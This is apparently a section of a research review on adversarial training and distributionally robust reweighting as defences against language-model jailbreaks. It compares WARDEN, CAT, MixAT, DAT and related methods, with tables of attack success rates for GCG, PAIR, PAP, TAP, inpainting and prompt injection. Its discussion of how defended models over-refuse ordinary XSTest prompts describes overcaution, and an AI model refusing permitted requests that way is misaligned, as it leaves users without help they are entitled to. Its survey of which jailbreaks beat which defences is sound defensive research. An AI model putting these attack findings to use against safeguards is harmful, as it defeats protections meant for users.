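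The effect of reweighting prompts also depends on the shape of the loss. CAPO uses a squared loss with a finite target, like the regression problem that Zhai and colleagues analysed. A model that met the target on every prompt would have zero gradient, however the prompts were weighted. CAT's loss has no minimum, but its gradient nearly vanishes once a prompt passes the cut-offs, so the weights have little effect there either.

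Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only linear models and very wide, fully connected networks, and that it assumes long training. But they doubt that early stopping is a general remedy, because in earlier comparisons on realistic datasets, DRO methods did not significantly improve on plain averaging even with early stopping.

The objection is easy to test for WARDEN. If the weights mainly affect how training proceeds and not the model it ends with, WARDEN's advantage over the base method should shrink when both train for several times as many steps. The advantage should also be small if plain CAPO already has losses near zero on its training prompts and fails only on new ones, since reweighting the training prompts can then do little about those failures.

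### Early reweighting methods for images

Plain adversarial training leaves image classifiers much weaker on some classes than on others. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Sow, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a model can classify 49% of attacked images correctly overall but only 14% in its weakest class. Several groups tried to correct this by reweighting the training loss.

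*Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) multiplied each image's loss by exp(−α × margin). The margin is the probability of the correct label minus that of the most likely wrong label, so it lies between −1 and 1. With α = 2, the largest possible weight is about 55 times the smallest. The bounded margin therefore limits the influence of a single bad sample, whereas a fixed temperature in WARDEN does not.

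They also proposed a new test in which the attacker picks vulnerable images more often, with probabilities set by the same exponential formula. On CIFAR-10, their weights raised the accuracy of TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, from 19.78% to 23.62% in this test. When the attacker picked all images equally often, accuracy rose only from 53.38% to 54.10%.

The larger gain may be partly an artefact of the test. The attacker's preferences depend on the model's margins, so if the model becomes less confident about every image, the attacker has less reason to prefer one image over another. The model's score then moves toward its ordinary accuracy even if it classifies no more images correctly.

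#### GAIRAT and its re-evaluation

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), or GAIRAT, measures how close an image is to the decision boundary by counting the attack steps needed to change its predicted label. Images that need fewer steps get larger weights. Training starts with equal weights because the boundary is not yet informative. On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT's reported accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack was 53.76%, compared with 46.73% for plain adversarial training.

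In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) showed that a small change to the attack removed much of this robustness. A classifier computes a raw score for each label and turns the scores into probabilities. Hitaj and colleagues multiplied the raw scores by ten while searching for the perturbation, which changes the gradients that the attack follows but not which label has the highest score. GAIRAT's accuracy fell to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack against plain adversarial training, where accuracy was 52.61%.

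A fair comparison uses the attack that does the most damage to each model. Under those attacks, GAIRAT classified 43.27% of images correctly and plain adversarial training 46.08%, so weighting the examples had made the model less robust. GAIRAT had masked the model's gradients, which made them a poor guide for the attack, but perturbations that fooled the model still existed. Running the original attack for 200 steps didn't reveal the problem.

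WARDEN needs a similar check for gradient masking. Xhonneux and colleagues found no sign of it in CAT and CAPO, but the GAIRAT results show that reweighting can introduce it into a method that didn't have it. Masking can't explain WARDEN-O's gain on direct requests with CAPO on Mistral-7B, because a direct request uses no gradients. It could explain some of the gains with CAT, which are mostly against GCG, a gradient-based attack. Rescaling the model's raw token scores during the GCG search would be an easy way to test this.

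#### A KL-weighted loss

Sow and colleagues' method, DONE, is closer to WARDEN. It weights each image in proportion to exp(ℓ_i/τ) and penalizes KL divergence rather than capping it, so the temperature τ is fixed in advance. Like Qi and colleagues' method, it keeps a running estimate of the mean exponential across batches. It also adjusts the gradient to account for how the best perturbation changes as the model learns, so comparing it with plain adversarial training doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

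Sow and colleagues tested DONE and the older methods with the 20-step gradient attack and with AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines several attacks. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly. MAIL is another method that computes weights from margins. The DONE row shows the variant that did best against AutoAttack.

| Training method | 20-step gradient attack | AutoAttack |
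|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 49.3 | 45.2 |
| Zeng and colleagues' weights | 49.5 | 40.9 |
| GAIRAT | 54.8 | 41.1 |
| MAIL | 55.1 | 44.1 |
| DONE | 57.7 | 45.6 |

Against AutoAttack, all three older methods did worse than plain adversarial training. One variant of DONE did better than plain training by 0.4 points, compared with 8.4 under the gradient attack, and its other two variants did worse. On other datasets, DONE's best variant gained 2.9 points on photographs of house numbers and 2.0 on STL10, another set of object photographs, but lost 0.1 on traffic signs.

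DONE's most relevant result is that accuracy on the weakest 30% of CIFAR-10 classes rose from 28.4% to 40.1%, which is the kind of improvement reweighting is meant to produce. However, Sow and colleagues measured this only with the gradient attack, and the overall gain under that attack almost disappeared under the stronger one.

### ARMOR, the direct ancestor

Birrell and Ebrahimi's ARMOR lets the adversary both move and reweight samples. It measures the cost of turning the training data into a new distribution in two stages: changing the weights, which costs a divergence such as KL, and then moving the samples, which costs something for each move. With KL divergence and a total budget of r, the loss is

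$$\min_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i^{\lambda}/\lambda}\Big)\Big\},\qquad \ell_i^{\lambda}=\max_{z}\big[L(\theta,z)-\lambda\,c(x_i,z)\big],$$

where c(x_i, z) is the cost of moving sample x_i to z. The price λ appears in both places. A higher λ makes the weights more equal and also keeps the samples closer to their original positions.

If the cost of moving a sample is zero within the perturbation budget and infinite beyond it, λ drops out of the inner search and the formula becomes WARDEN's loss with κ = 0. Birrell and Ebrahimi used this cost when they added ARMOR to TRADES and MART, so these versions are very close to WARDEN for images, although the experiments also used divergences other than KL.

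The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent. UDR is Bui and colleagues' softer limit on movement, without reweighting.

| Dataset and base method | Base method | With UDR | With ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training | 42.5 | 48.4 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 49.1 | 49.9 | 51.8 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 48.2 | 49.1 | 50.6 |
| CIFAR-100, plain adversarial training | 39.3 | 41.9 | 43.8 |
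| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 46.7 | 47.8 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 44.8 | 48.5 | 50.2 |

The gains Birrell and Ebrahimi emphasize, 1.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100, are the largest differences between ARMOR and the matching UDR method. The smallest is 0.2 points. For TRADES and MART, the base method is a better comparison, because ARMOR kept that method's limit on movement and added only the weights. Over the base method, ARMOR gained 2.7 points with TRADES and 2.4 with MART on CIFAR-10, and 3.2 and 5.4 on CIFAR-100.

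With 10,000 test images, a difference of more than about 1.4 points is unlikely to come from the choice of images alone. But Birrell and Ebrahimi took the figures for TRADES and MART from Bui and colleagues' paper instead of retraining the models, so differences in code or random variation in training could account for some of the gain.

ARMOR's gains, unlike GAIRAT's, didn't vanish under a stronger attack. In three of the four comparisons with TRADES and MART, ARMOR gained more against AutoAttack than against a 200-step gradient attack. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was unchanged in one comparison and slightly lower, by 0.9 to 2.6 points, in the other three.

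In preliminary tests on handwritten digits, the choice of divergence made little difference. Accuracy under a gradient attack was between 97.3% and 98.1% for KL and two other families of divergence, compared with 97.1% for plain adversarial training. How the weights depend on the loss seems to matter more than the choice of divergence, since GAIRAT's hand-designed weights failed where ARMOR's worked.

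### Language models trained for a shift in preferences

Language-model researchers have also used DRO when nobody is attacking the model. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), Xu, Vemuri and colleagues address the problem that a model's eventual users may not share the fixed set of human preferences it was trained on. They developed two robust versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method behind CAPO's loss. WDPO uses a Wasserstein ball around the preference data, and KLDPO uses a KL ball. KLDPO is therefore similar to WARDEN with CAPO, but without the embedding attack. They report that both methods substantially improved alignment when preferences shifted between training and testing.

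In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) criticise these methods for needing too much data and relying on brittle heuristics. Their alternative, DRO-REBEL, has the model generate pairs of answers during training and fits the difference in their rewards. The KL version reweights the samples, and the chi-square version solves for a single number, much as WARDEN-O does. Sahu and Wells report better results than earlier robust and non-robust methods on three sets of tests.

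Sahu and Wells argue for DRO-REBEL partly on how fast its estimation error shrinks with the number of samples n. In a simplified setting, they prove a bound on the squared error that shrinks like 1/n, whereas earlier proofs for WDPO and KLDPO gave a bound that shrinks like 1/√n. Quadrupling the data cuts the first bound to a quarter and the second to half. But their technique also gives the 1/n rate for WDPO and KLDPO, so the slower rate came from the earlier proofs, not from the methods.

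These results support the claim that DRO can usefully change a fine-tuned language model, despite the objection that the effect of the weights fades during training. They are weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because a small ambiguity set roughly describes a new group of users whose preferences may differ moderately from those in the training data, whereas an attacker can put all the weight on one prompt. Gao and colleagues' finding that dropping the hardest preference pairs improved average answers also suggests that the best weights depend on whether the developer cares about the average or the worst group.

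### Rare bad answers to the same prompt

Other work targets the bad answers a model sometimes gives because its tokens are chosen with some randomness. In *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues tried to reduce rare toxic or negative outputs by replacing the average reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback with CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Their method samples answers, ranks them by reward and updates the model on the low-reward ones. They tested it on three text-generation tasks with GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

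In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that training for a fixed α requires a separate model for every level of caution. They trained one model that takes α as an input, so that α can be adjusted after training. For each prompt and each α, a small network learns the reward below which an answer counts as part of the worst fraction. Training then penalises answers in proportion to how far they fall below that threshold. In tests with models from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable model performed about as well as models trained for a single α. Changing the model's parameters according to α controlled its caution more reliably than stating α in the prompt. In a defence against jailbreaks, the operator would have to be the one who sets α, because an attacker would choose the least cautious setting.

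Liu and colleagues' formula applies CVaR to the answers to each prompt, then averages the results over prompts. WARDEN instead gives each prompt one loss and puts more weight on the worst prompts. The two methods therefore address different attackers. In the earlier example of 100 prompts, reweighting prompts couldn't help model A, whose refusals each failed 2% of the time. CVaR over sampled answers would target those failures directly.

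Sampling has a drawback when failures are rare, because the model can learn only from the bad answers it happens to produce. If a prompt has a 2% chance of getting a harmful answer, eight samples will include a harmful answer only about 15% of the time. CAT and CAPO avoid this problem by computing the probability of a chosen harmful answer directly, but the model then learns nothing about harmful answers worded very differently.

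### How large a gain should one expect?

The image experiments that used principled weights and a strong attack are the best guide. ARMOR's additions to TRADES and MART reduced the share of misclassified images by a relative 5% to 10%. On the standard datasets, the effect of DONE's best variants ranged from almost no change to a 5% reduction.

WARDEN's reported gains are much larger than those in the image experiments. In each of the 14 comparisons where it lowered the average attack success rate, the relative reduction was at least 12%, and for CAPO with WARDEN-O on Mistral-7B it was 53%. Reweighting may suit jailbreaks better, because an average loss obscures failures most when they are rare. A language model trained with CAT fails on a small minority of prompts, whereas the image classifiers still failed on about half of all attacked images. But the WARDEN figures come from tests with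 40 requests and single training runs, and its settings were tuned while those of the base methods were not. If a larger replication found that WARDEN cut attack success by about a tenth, that would match the image experiments, while a cut of half would be well beyond anything they showed against a strong attack.

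## Does it protect against attacks unlike those used in training?

WARDEN can only change how much each training prompt counts. The KL divergence becomes infinite if the adversary gives any weight to a prompt that isn't in the batch, so no radius r allows this. Once r reaches log n for a batch of n prompts, raising it further has no effect, because the adversary can already put all the weight on one prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that extra weight on the hard examples an attack has found doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

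The inner search extends coverage slightly, since each prompt represents every point within the perturbation budget ε. A paraphrase usually lies outside that region because it tends to have a different number of tokens from the original request, and shifting the original's embeddings can't add or remove tokens.

A model may still generalise beyond its training prompts. CAT protects against GCG suffixes even though it never trains on them, and most of WARDEN's gains with CAT are against GCG. Attacks that completely reword the request are a harder test of this protection.

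### Paraphrases and attacker models

Dékány and colleagues tested CAT and MixAT against the four attacks that WARDEN's evaluation later used, and against three more. PAP rewrites a request using persuasion techniques, PAIR uses a second language model to keep revising the request, and TAP does the same but follows several lines of revision at once. The last column gives the at-least-one attack success rate, which is the share of requests on which any of the seven attacks succeeded. All figures are percentages of 40 requests.

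| Model and method | Direct | Human | AutoDAN | GCG | PAP | TAP | PAIR | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT (released) | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 40 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 70 |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 0 | 5 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7.5 | 30 | 47.5 | 70 | 82.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 30 | 62.5 | 72.5 | 92.5 |
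| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, CAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 40 | 65 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MixAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The four attacks in WARDEN's evaluation each succeeded on at most 12.5% of requests against these CAT models, while the other three attacks (PAIR, PAP and TAP) each succeeded on at least 27.5%. PAIR's rates vary a lot between runs, but the gap appears on all four models and also with PAP and TAP.

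MixAT trains on PAP paraphrases, so its success against PAP is expected. It doesn't train on prompts from PAIR or TAP, so the low attack success rates there show that protection can extend from one kind of rewording to another. However, GCG succeeded more often against MixAT than against CAT on both Zephyr and Llama-3.

Training on paraphrases without an embedding attack left nearly the opposite weakness. On Zephyr, PAP succeeded on 2.5% of requests and TAP on 5%, but GCG succeeded on 55% and human jailbreaks on 57.5%. At least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of requests, slightly worse than CAT.

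The attacks also have to keep up with the model. Dékány and colleagues tried generating all of MixAT's adversarial examples in advance, against the original model. The at-least-one rate doubled from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3. (Their main table gives 15% for the standard Zephyr model, a difference of one request.)

### What WARDEN's average leaves out

Zhang and colleagues evaluated WARDEN on the 40-request test from Dékány and colleagues but left out three of its seven attacks: PAP, TAP and PAIR. They also reported the average success rate across attacks instead of the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. Both choices make a model look safer. In Dékány and colleagues' results for the released CAT version of Zephyr, the average success rate is 3.75% over the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues kept and 20% over all seven, but at least one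 of the seven succeeds on 70% of requests.

*Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) distinguishes between two kinds of attacker on image classifiers. Training on the average over several kinds of attack prepares a model for an attacker who picks one at random, while training on the worst kind prepares it for an attacker who can use any of them. The second attacker is more realistic for jailbreaks.

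WARDEN's published rates for four attacks limit the possible values of its at-least-one rate, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. This rate can't be lower than the highest single rate or higher than the sum of all four. Assuming one result per request for each attack, the at-least-one rate on Mistral-7B is between 32.5% and 40% for plain CAT and between 17.5% and 22.5% for CAT with WARDEN-L, so CAT with WARDEN-L would still do better on this stricter measure. For CAPO with WARDEN-O on the same model, the range is 32.5% to 82.5%, so the reported average of 20.6% greatly understates how often an attacker who tried all four attacks would succeed.

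These limits don't cover the three missing attacks. Reweighting might help against paraphrases if they share weaknesses with the prompts that are hardest under embedding shifts. It might also do nothing, or divert training toward weaknesses that exist only in the embedding space. Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with all three possibilities.

### Changing which prompts the model sees

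Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), from Hu and colleagues, addresses coverage directly by changing which prompts are included in the training loss. It still averages the loss over those prompts, so despite its name, it is not a form of distributionally robust optimization.

Hu and colleagues distinguish two sources of error in adversarial training. The inner search may miss the worst perturbation of a prompt, and the training prompts may poorly represent the range of real prompts. They argue that earlier methods mainly addressed the first problem, which leaves models vulnerable to ordinary rewordings. WARDEN addresses neither, because it takes the prompts and their perturbations as given.

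DAT gets its prompts from a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position, not just continue from left to right, so it can write prompts that would plausibly lead to a given harmful answer. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 candidates for each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set and kept the 16 that worked best on the model they wanted to protect, for a total of 1,600 training prompts. They then ran CAT's embedding attack on each prompt and trained the model on the average of CAT's losses.

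In tests on several other models, prompts of this kind transferred much better than GCG suffixes. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the prompts exploit patterns common to the text most models learn from, rather than quirks of one model.

They tested the trained models on 100 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, with five attacks:

- GCG and PAIR, as before.
- Random changes to a request's characters, which scramble the letters inside words, switch capitals and alter single characters.
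- Direct requests, with 1,000 sampled answers to each.
- Inpainting, which uses prompts written by a diffusion language model.

The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column is the share of XSTest prompts answered, where higher is better.

| Model and method | GCG | PAIR | Random changes | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B**, original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
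| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| DAT without embedding attack | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-14B**, original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

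The any-attack rate dropped from 88% to 36% on Llama-3 and from 93% to 18% on Qwen, which is far too large a change to be chance. But most of the drop comes from inpainting, an attack that generates its prompts by the same method as DAT's training. DAT's advantage on that attack is therefore weak evidence that it protects against attacks unlike those in training.

The other four attacks are a fairer test. On Llama-3, at least one of them succeeds on 13% to 17% of requests with CAT and 8% to 18% with DAT, so there is no clear difference. On Qwen, DAT does better, with at most 8% compared with at least 14% for CAT. Hu and colleagues motivate DAT with requests translated or put into the past tense, but their five attacks include neither kind of request.

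Differences in settings also weaken the comparison with CAT. Hu and colleagues state that they tuned all settings on CAT and reused them for DAT, but their appendix lists different values for the two methods. On Llama-3, DAT had half CAT's learning rate, half its batch size and nearly twice its weight on the utility loss. On Qwen, DAT's embedding attack ran for 40 steps, compared with 20 for CAT.

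DAT increases over-refusal about as much as other adversarial training does. Llama-3 trained with DAT answered exactly the same share of XSTest prompts as Llama-3 trained with CAT, about 20 points less than the original model. On Qwen, DAT lowered that share by 28 points, eight more than CAT did, and lowered scores on the two ARC science tests by about four points. When Hu and colleagues varied the strength of training on Llama-3, models trained with DAT resisted inpainting better than CAT or MixAT models that answered the same share of XSTest prompts.

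### Which part of DAT does the work?

Without the embedding attack in training, DAT resists inpainting even better, but attacks that randomly change the text succeed on 88% of requests. New prompts and embedding shifts therefore address different weaknesses, much as paraphrases and embedding shifts do in MixAT.

Increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from one to 16 also reduced inpainting's success rate on Llama-3 from 54% to 22%, while XSTest scores stayed near 40%. The main table lists a 32% success rate and a higher XSTest score for what should be the same setting, so the two models probably differ in their balance between robustness and refusal.

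The choice of prompts mattered as much as their number. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 candidates and another on the 16 least effective. At equal XSTest scores, inpainting succeeded 22% of the time against the first model and 61% of the time against the second. Even training on a single effective prompt per behaviour worked better than training on 16 ineffective ones.

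This filter is an extreme form of reweighting. Keeping 16 of 1,000 candidates and weighting them equally gives a KL divergence of log 62.5, or about 4.1, from equal weights on all 1,000, while WARDEN's usual radius is 0.1. The result supports concentrating on hard prompts, but under favourable conditions, because every candidate was ordinary text that someone could send and a judge had scored the answers it produced. The highest-loss examples in a WARDEN batch aren't guaranteed to be text that someone could send, and no judge has scored the answers they produce.

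### The guarantee and its assumptions

Hu and colleagues prove that training on generated prompts can stand in for training on real ones if the generator is accurate enough. Let R_real be the average adversarial loss over the real prompts that lead to harmful answers, and R_gen the average over generated ones. Suppose every loss lies between −M and M, and let d be the total variation distance between the real and generated prompts for a given answer, averaged over answers. Then

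$$|R_{\text{real}}(\theta)-R_{\text{gen}}(\theta)|\le 2Md.$$

A distance of d means that moving a share d of the probability turns one distribution into the other. Each unit moved can change the average loss by at most 2M, so the two averages differ by at most 2Md, which is 1 when M = 5 and d = 0.1.

The bound is only useful when d is small, and nobody can measure d for open-ended text. If the generator misses most of the ways people phrase harmful requests, d is close to 1 and the bound is close to 2M, which holds for any two distributions. The bound also assumes that losses are bounded, but CAT's loss has no lower limit. Hu and colleagues note that clipping the loss would fix this, but they removed CAT's cut-offs because training worked better without them.

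The filter creates a larger gap between the theorem and the method. DAT trains on the most effective 1.6% of the generator's prompts, and the distance between those prompts and the generator's full output is about 0.98, so the theorem doesn't describe the distribution DAT trains on. The theorem also bounds an average over real prompts, but an attacker looks for the prompts where the loss is highest.

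### Ambiguity sets that reach beyond the data

DRO can also look for new kinds of input if the ambiguity set allows them. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, build such a set from a generative model, which learns to produce new samples resembling its training data. The adversary controls the generator's parameters φ:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_\varphi}[L(\theta,x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\varphi)\le B.$$

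P_φ is the distribution of generated samples, J(φ) is the generator's loss at reproducing the original data, and B is a budget. The adversary looks for a generator that produces samples the model finds hard but can still reproduce the original data.

Wen and Yang prove that KL(P‖P_φ), where P is the distribution of the original data, is at most J(φ) plus terms that don't depend on φ. WARDEN limits the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(Q‖P), where Q is the adversary's distribution. This prevents the adversary from adding samples that P never produces, which a limit on KL(P‖Q) can allow. Suppose the training data contain two kinds of prompt in equal numbers, and Q contains 45% of each and 10% of a third kind. KL(Q‖P) is infinite because P never produces the third kind, but KL(P‖Q) is only log(0.5/0.45), or about 0.11.

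That penalty is the same whether the new 10% consists of realistic jailbreaks or gibberish. The reversed KL divergence allows new prompts but doesn't keep them realistic, so their realism depends on what the generator can produce.

Training alternates between the generator and the model. The generator learns by trial and error to produce samples with high losses, while a penalty weight on J rises whenever J exceeds the budget, much as λ does in WARDEN-L. The model then trains on a fresh batch of generated samples.

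Wen and Yang tested the method mainly on forecasting from electricity records. They trained on Californian data from 2023 and 2024 and tested on 14 datasets from other years or regions. The average squared error was 0.045 with ordinary training, 0.029 with KL reweighting and 0.016 with the generative set. Adding generated data without an adversary gave 0.027. This setup is the closest counterpart to DAT, whose prompt generator doesn't change as the model learns. *3D-Learning* (2026) uses a similar set, also built from a diffusion model, for problems in which a forecast is used to make a decision.

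### Weighting kinds of attack

Another approach keeps a fixed list of attack types and gives more weight to those that do the most damage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, did this for image classifiers. With K kinds of attack, and F_k as the loss after the strongest attack of kind k, the adversary solves

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_kF_k-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(w_k-\frac1K\Big)^2.$$

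A larger penalty γ makes the weights more equal, as a higher temperature does in WARDEN. As long as no weight reaches zero, the weights are w_k = 1/K + (F_k − F̄)/γ, where F̄ is the mean of the F_k. For three attacks with losses of 1, 2 and 6 and γ = 10, the weights are about 13%, 23% and 63%.

Wang and colleagues choose these weights separately for each image, which matters for the at-least-one rate. Suppose two attacks each succeed on ten of 100 requests. The at-least-one rate is 10% if they succeed on the same ten, and 20% if they never succeed on the same request. Each attack's average loss may be the same in both cases, so using one weight per attack for the whole dataset can't distinguish them, but taking the worst attack on each request can.

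Wang and colleagues report better worst-case robustness than with ordinary adversarial training. However, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found that training image models on the strongest of several separate attacks doesn't necessarily minimise the worst-case error. It proposes a single search that combines all the attacks at each step. MixAT's results also suggest that combining attacks helps language models. With MixAT, at least one attack succeeded on 15% of prompts for Zephyr and 25% for Llama-3, compared with 22.5% and 37.5% for a simpler mixture that kept paraphrases and embedding shifts in separate batches.

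*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps one weight per attack and adjusts it gradually over training. At each step, the method draws an attack at random, with probabilities given by the weights. The researchers object to solving for the worst weights exactly, as WARDEN-O does, because early in training a high loss may only mean that the model hasn't learned much yet. Their method beat ordinary training and several DRO methods on handwritten digits. But the test used a small network and measured average accuracy over the attacks, so it doesn't show whether the most damaging attack became less effective. They warn that gains are unlikely if the groups are arbitrary.

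Group weights can also work in language models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) grouped mathematics problems by difficulty and raised the share solved at the first attempt in the worst group from 33.9% to 39.6%. An earlier version of the weighting reached 37.7% but concentrated on about 12 groups, while the better version spread the weight over about 24.

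As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of generative ambiguity sets or learned weights over attack types against jailbreaks.

### Could reweighting and wider sampling work together?

The two approaches are compatible in principle, because DAT averages the CAT losses of individual prompts, and WARDEN's aggregate could replace that average without any other change. DAT could still be improved, since inpainting still succeeds on 32% of requests against Llama-3. DAT's filter also keeps only prompts that have already worked on the original model, so fewer of its hardest prompts should be mislabeled harmless requests.

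DAT's settings would make the combination awkward, though. Half of each batch of eight is ordinary conversations, which leaves about four harmful prompts to compare. DAT also limits the number of attack steps but puts almost no limit on the size of the embedding shift, so a prompt's loss may depend more on how far the attack moved it than on its wording. Computing the weights from the unperturbed prompts would avoid this, but the result would no longer be the worst-case loss that WARDEN's mathematics describes.

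MixAT with WARDEN-L is the closest to a combined method that anyone has tested. It did well in Zhang and colleagues' evaluation, but that evaluation didn't include PAP, TAP or PAIR, so it provides little evidence about coverage. The weights also can't shift between plain and paraphrased prompts. Feoktistov and colleagues' approach could address this by learning what share of batches to paraphrase. Dékány and colleagues found that too few paraphrases left models weak against PAP, while too many could leave them weak against direct requests, so the best share may well change during training.

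### How much work does the attacker have to do?

A success rate does not show whether a jailbreak took one attempt or hours of computation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) plot the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded against the number of arithmetic operations the attacker has used. They summarise the curve by the computation needed to succeed on half the requests. By this measure, a defence could be worthwhile even if it only increased the computation that attacks need.

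Measuring the computation an attack needs can lead to a different conclusion than measuring its success rate. GCG needed twenty times as much computation to break half the requests on the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as on the one with 0.5 billion. An attack that uses ready-made templates needed only 2.8 times as much, and its success rate after ten attempts barely changed, from 99% to 94%. WARDEN's evaluation includes GCG but not PAIR, which needed about a tenth of GCG's computation on the 7-billion-parameter model.

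Ehghaghi and colleagues also found a case where a model became more resistant to one kind of attack but more vulnerable to another. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B that its developers trained further on harmful prompts in natural language. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% against the original to 75% against this version, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%.

All these figures come from at most ten steps per attack, whereas Dékány and colleagues ran GCG for 500. Even if GCG never reaches a 50% success rate against a model in ten steps, the model may still fail after more. Ehghaghi and colleagues also acknowledge that they ran no adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed against a particular defence.

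### Attacks fitted to the defence

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures robustness using adaptive attacks with full access to the model and its defence. These attacks give only an upper bound on worst-case robustness, since a better attack may exist, and fixed attacks give a looser bound. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against 12 recent defences originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates.

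Adaptive attacks can also change which defence looks better. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two ways of training a model to treat a manipulated prompt like a clean one. One method matches the model's outputs on the two prompts, and the other matches its internal activations. One of their tests was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes.

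On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against output training and 29.6% against activation training. Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model. These attackers reversed the ranking, succeeding 57.4% of the time against output training and 37.0% against activation training. The two tests used different tasks, so the exact changes in these rates mean little.

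Some defences withstand adaptive attacks. In Shah and colleagues' jailbreak tests, trained attackers broke undefended models nearly every time but almost never succeeded against three of the five models with activation training.

WARDEN's evaluation is partly adaptive, because GCG and AutoDAN search for prompts that work on the model under test. But both search for prompts that make a chosen compliant answer more likely, and CAT's training makes such answers less likely. The tests therefore target behavior that the model was already trained to avoid. Zhang and colleagues did not train an attacker against their finished models or try attacks designed to produce other answers.
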